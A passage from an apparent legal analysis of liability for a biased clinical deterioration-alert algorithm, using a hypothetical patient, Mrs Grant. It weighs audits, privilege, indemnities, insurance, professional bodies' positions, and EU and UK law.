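| Audits and keeps the tool, with safeguards and written clinical reasons | Moderate: depends on whether the reasons are sound | Low to moderate |
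| Audits and does nothing | Highest, with possible punitive damages under state law | Highest: the minutes prove knowledge |

A hospital that doesn't know its tool is biased has some protection against discrimination claims. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), a case about sexual harassment at a school, the Supreme Court allowed damages under Title IX only if an official with power to act knew of the discrimination and was deliberately indifferent to it. Many courts use a similar test when disabled patients seek damages. A hospital that avoids audits gains this protection but increases its risk from negligence claims. After *Cummings*, these are usually worth more than discrimination claims, because they can cover lifelong care, lost earnings and suffering.

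Audits also reduce the number of people who might sue. In the invented audit, the alert missed 90 deteriorating patients in group B each year, and equal sensitivity would cut that to 60. If claims fell in proportion, the hospital would pay more in total only if the audit made each remaining claim over 50% more expensive. The audit is more likely to make claims cheaper, since the hospital could show that it found the problem and corrected it. A patient's expert can calculate the gap from the hospital's records even if the hospital never does an audit.

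A hospital therefore has the least exposure to liability if it audits its tools and acts on the results. This argument does not apply to a hospital that audits but does not act, as Mrs Grant's did. Before an audit starts, the committee should know who can order a correction and which precautions staff can take in the same week that a problem is found.

### What a hospital can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege gives limited protection to hospitals that hope to keep their audits private. It covers confidential communications that seek or give legal advice, but under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) it does not cover the underlying facts. A hospital can withhold its lawyer's opinion of a gap between patient groups, but not the scores and outcomes that show the gap. Sending a routine quality report to a lawyer does not make it privileged. A separate rule protects material that a party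 prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but hospitals rarely run yearly audits for that reason.

Most states protect peer review, in which clinicians assess colleagues' care in confidence. Some of these laws may not cover a committee that reviews software. They also offer little protection in federal court, where judges have often refused to recognise peer review privilege, including in discrimination cases. A hospital's committee minutes could therefore stay confidential in a malpractice case but not in a civil rights case over the same incident.

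The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers stronger protection for analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects safety reports. The Act does not cover the medical record or, in HHS's view, records that a hospital keeps to meet other legal obligations. That reading would probably exclude an audit done to comply with 92.210.

A hospital that keeps its audit secret can't also get credit for it in court, and courts rarely let a party rely on the helpful parts of a document while withholding the rest. Hospitals would do better to assume that a jury will read the audit and the committee's decision, and to keep candid discussion of legal risk in separate advice from a lawyer.

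The decision record should include the size of the gap, the options the committee considered, the reasons for its decision, the temporary precautions, who is responsible for the next step, and when it is due. An entry of only "Await vendor update" would be hard to defend after Mrs Grant's injury. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025) recommends a checklist or form for each assessment and written procedures for how staff may use a tool.

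In *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, Anand and Sinha (2026) advise clinicians to record the model and its version, the output, whether they accepted it, and why. Nobody can do this for every hour without an alert, so the software has to log those hours itself.

If a hospital corrects the alert after Mrs Grant's injury, the federal rules of evidence and similar state rules generally prevent her from using the correction to prove earlier negligence or a defect.

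### When indemnities, disclaimers and insurance help

A vendor's indemnity can reimburse the hospital, but Mrs Grant can still sue the hospital. Suppose a jury awards her $2 million and finds the hospital 70% responsible and the vendor 30%. In a state where she can collect the whole award from either defendant, the hospital may have to pay the full $2 million and then seek the vendor's $600,000 share. If their contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, the hospital is left paying $1.8 million.

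An indemnity for bias that the vendor knew about and concealed is most useful when the hospital first learns of the bias from the lawsuit. Here, the vendor would argue that the hospital's audit had revealed the bias seven months before the injury. The hospital should have sent the vendor its results in March, demanded a correction and stated in writing that it was not giving up its rights. Even if it had done so, the indemnity would probably not cover losses caused by the committee's decision to wait.

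A vendor's disclaimer binds the hospital that agreed to it and may prevent the hospital from recovering its losses from the vendor. Mrs Grant never signed the contract, so it doesn't normally waive her rights. However, as the Alabama case shows, the disclaimer's wording can still help the vendor as evidence that it left clinical decisions to doctors. A hospital is unlikely to gain much from a disclaimer on its own admission form. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue for negligence.

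Insurance may also have gaps. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for AI in some professional and management policies. A conventional deterioration alert is not generative AI, and patients' injuries usually fall under a separate malpractice policy, so the Verisk exclusions might not affect Mrs Grant's claim. A provider should still ask its malpractice insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers clinical algorithms, and check for exclusions of discrimination and punitive damages. It should also ask whether it must report a bad audit result before renewal, because insurers can refuse claims that arise from problems a customer knew about and did not disclose.

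### Who doctors, hospitals and vendors think should pay

Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a 2026 issue brief in which the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control how others build and deploy it. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

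Bettelheim reports that the association went further in November and asked for legislation to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the association wants that organisation or the vendor to be held responsible for harmful errors.

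The last proposal suits Mrs Grant's case well. The ward staff did not choose the alert, could not switch it off and had no access to the audit. A general shield for physicians is harder to justify. "Used as intended" could cover a doctor who ignored obvious signs of illness because the score was low, and a patient could receive no compensation if the hospital and vendor also had good defences. The association represents doctors, so it clearly has an interest in the outcome.

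Bettelheim also reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are too opaque for customers to find their flaws. This is reasonable for hidden coding errors but much less so for bias, because the hospital has its patients' outcomes and the vendor often does not. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If hospitals and vendors each left monitoring to the other, nobody would compare results for patients like Mrs Grant.

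### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of the obstacles that a US patient faces. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and states that software, including AI, is a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor cannot exclude this liability by contract.

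The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving a claim against an opaque tool. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

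In an EU country, Mrs Grant could use the audit to make her claim plausible and then demand the vendor's test results for patients with dark skin. The presumption might help her prove causation, but the one-in-three chance calculated earlier would probably not count as likely. An alert that entered the market before the deadline stays under the old rules, but it can count as a new product if it is substantially modified later. A hospital that retrains a model itself can take on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control.

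Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. The directive also does not cover a hospital that merely used the alert badly, which remains subject to each country's own law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but later withdrew it.

### Negligence and indemnity in the United Kingdom

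In England, Mrs Grant would normally sue the National Health Service trust that runs the hospital. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the clinician did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. The trust might find experts who would have kept the alert while waiting for an update, but it would find it harder to give a logical reason for not telling the nurses.

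Berz raises another possible claim, that the hospital failed to disclose a risk. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. Berz argues that if a hospital knows a tool is less reliable for a certain group, it may have to tell patients in that group about the higher risk of misdiagnosis. The duty might not arise if nobody had tested the tool on that group, so an audit that revealed the weakness could create it. Mrs Grant would also have to show that the information would have changed what happened, for example because she would have insisted on a blood test.

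English courts are less willing than those in some US states to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance because the patient was unlikely to survive long term even without the delay. In England, as in most of the United States, Mrs Grant would need evidence about her own score.

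Individual staff face less financial risk than in the United States. NHS Resolution, a public body, runs an indemnity scheme that pays clinical negligence claims against trusts, so nurses and doctors do not normally pay damages for their NHS work. Private practice needs separate cover. In 2023 Health Education England noted that there was little case law on liability for clinical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, citing an opinion article by Sokol, reports that by September 2026 NHS Resolution had received its first claims that identified AI as a possible factor.

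A claim against the vendor would fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The Act predates cloud software, and it is uncertain whether it covers a program with no physical form. Anand and Sinha propose that clinicians should remain primarily responsible, vendors should pay for defective designs and updates, and a no-fault fund should cover the remaining cases. Such a fund would compensate patients like Mrs Grant who cannot prove which failure hurt them, but someone would still have to investigate and correct the alert.

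Mrs Grant could also claim indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Unlike a US court after *Cummings*, an English county court can compensate her for injured feelings. If the trust did not intend to discriminate, the court must first consider other remedies, such as a declaration that the trust broke the law.
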